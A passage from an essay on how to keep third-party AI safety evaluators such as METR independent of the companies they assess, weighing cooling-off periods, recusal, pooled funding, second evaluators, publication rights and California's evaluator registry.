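| Several evaluators | Moderate, and small if they share donors and fears | Moderate |
| Right to publish without a veto | Large against suppression, small against self-censorship | Moderate |
| California's registry and standards | Unknown until the rules are clear | Moderate |

A company can make a future job, unlike a past one, depend on what an evaluator reports. An evaluator who left OpenAI two years ago may have loyalties or grudges, but also knows how OpenAI works, and disclosing the past job may be enough. An evaluator who wants to join Anthropic next spring shouldn't be evaluating it. METR could set a cooling-off period, forbidding its evaluators to discuss jobs with a company during an assessment and for a year afterwards. Some good people would then refuse the work, since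 many of them would like to work at AI companies next.

Recusal, the cardiologists' rule, would suit cases that a ban doesn't cover. An evaluator whose brother works at Anthropic could explain how a test works, then leave the room while colleagues interpret the results. Recusal takes little effort, but it only helps if most of the team have no conflict. It can't address METR's need for access, because everyone at METR shares that need.

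**Pooled and public funding.** Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares AI evaluators to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

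METR already refuses companies' money, so a pooled fund would mainly reduce its reliance on a few donors. Letting the fund choose the evaluators, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, would help more. If Anthropic had to admit whichever evaluator the fund sent, METR could write a harsh report without risking its next invitation. In the invented example above, the evaluator could expect nine more reviews whatever it wrote.

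Government funding can also put pressure on evaluators. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office and lists the AI Security Institute among its supporters. An American agency might not be a neutral funder while the White House is writing memos against effective altruism. A fund backed by several governments and companies, none of which could dismiss an evaluator alone, would be safer.

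A second evaluator makes it harder for the first to hide something, but only if the two don't have the same reasons to hide it. Two EA-funded groups that both hope to be invited back by Anthropic might soften the same finding. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Faculty presumably has more commercial interests and fewer ties to EA than METR, which makes it useful as a second evaluator. For now, both partners have narrower access than METR and fewer rights to publish, so neither could easily contradict METR about Anthropic as a whole.

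The best part of the October terms is that Anthropic has no veto over publication, so it can't block a report it dislikes. METR could still leave out a sentence it expects Anthropic to dislike. To address redactions, a second evaluator, chosen by somebody other than Anthropic and METR, could read the unredacted November assessment and publish one page on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Anthropic's confidential information would stay private, but the public would no longer have to rely on METR's word alone.

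In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should require the most powerful AI companies to accept embedded evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who worked on the laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

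A registry doesn't remove that fear. If the public takes registration for approval, it may make an evaluator look more independent than it is. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they accept an audit only because the law requires it. But a law is the surest way to take the choice of evaluator away from the company. California would reduce bias more by assigning evaluators to companies, or by letting companies reject one only for stated reasons, than by registering them.

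These remedies don't improve the tests themselves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings in which evaluators tested the model. A fully independent evaluator could therefore still call a dangerous model safe by mistake.
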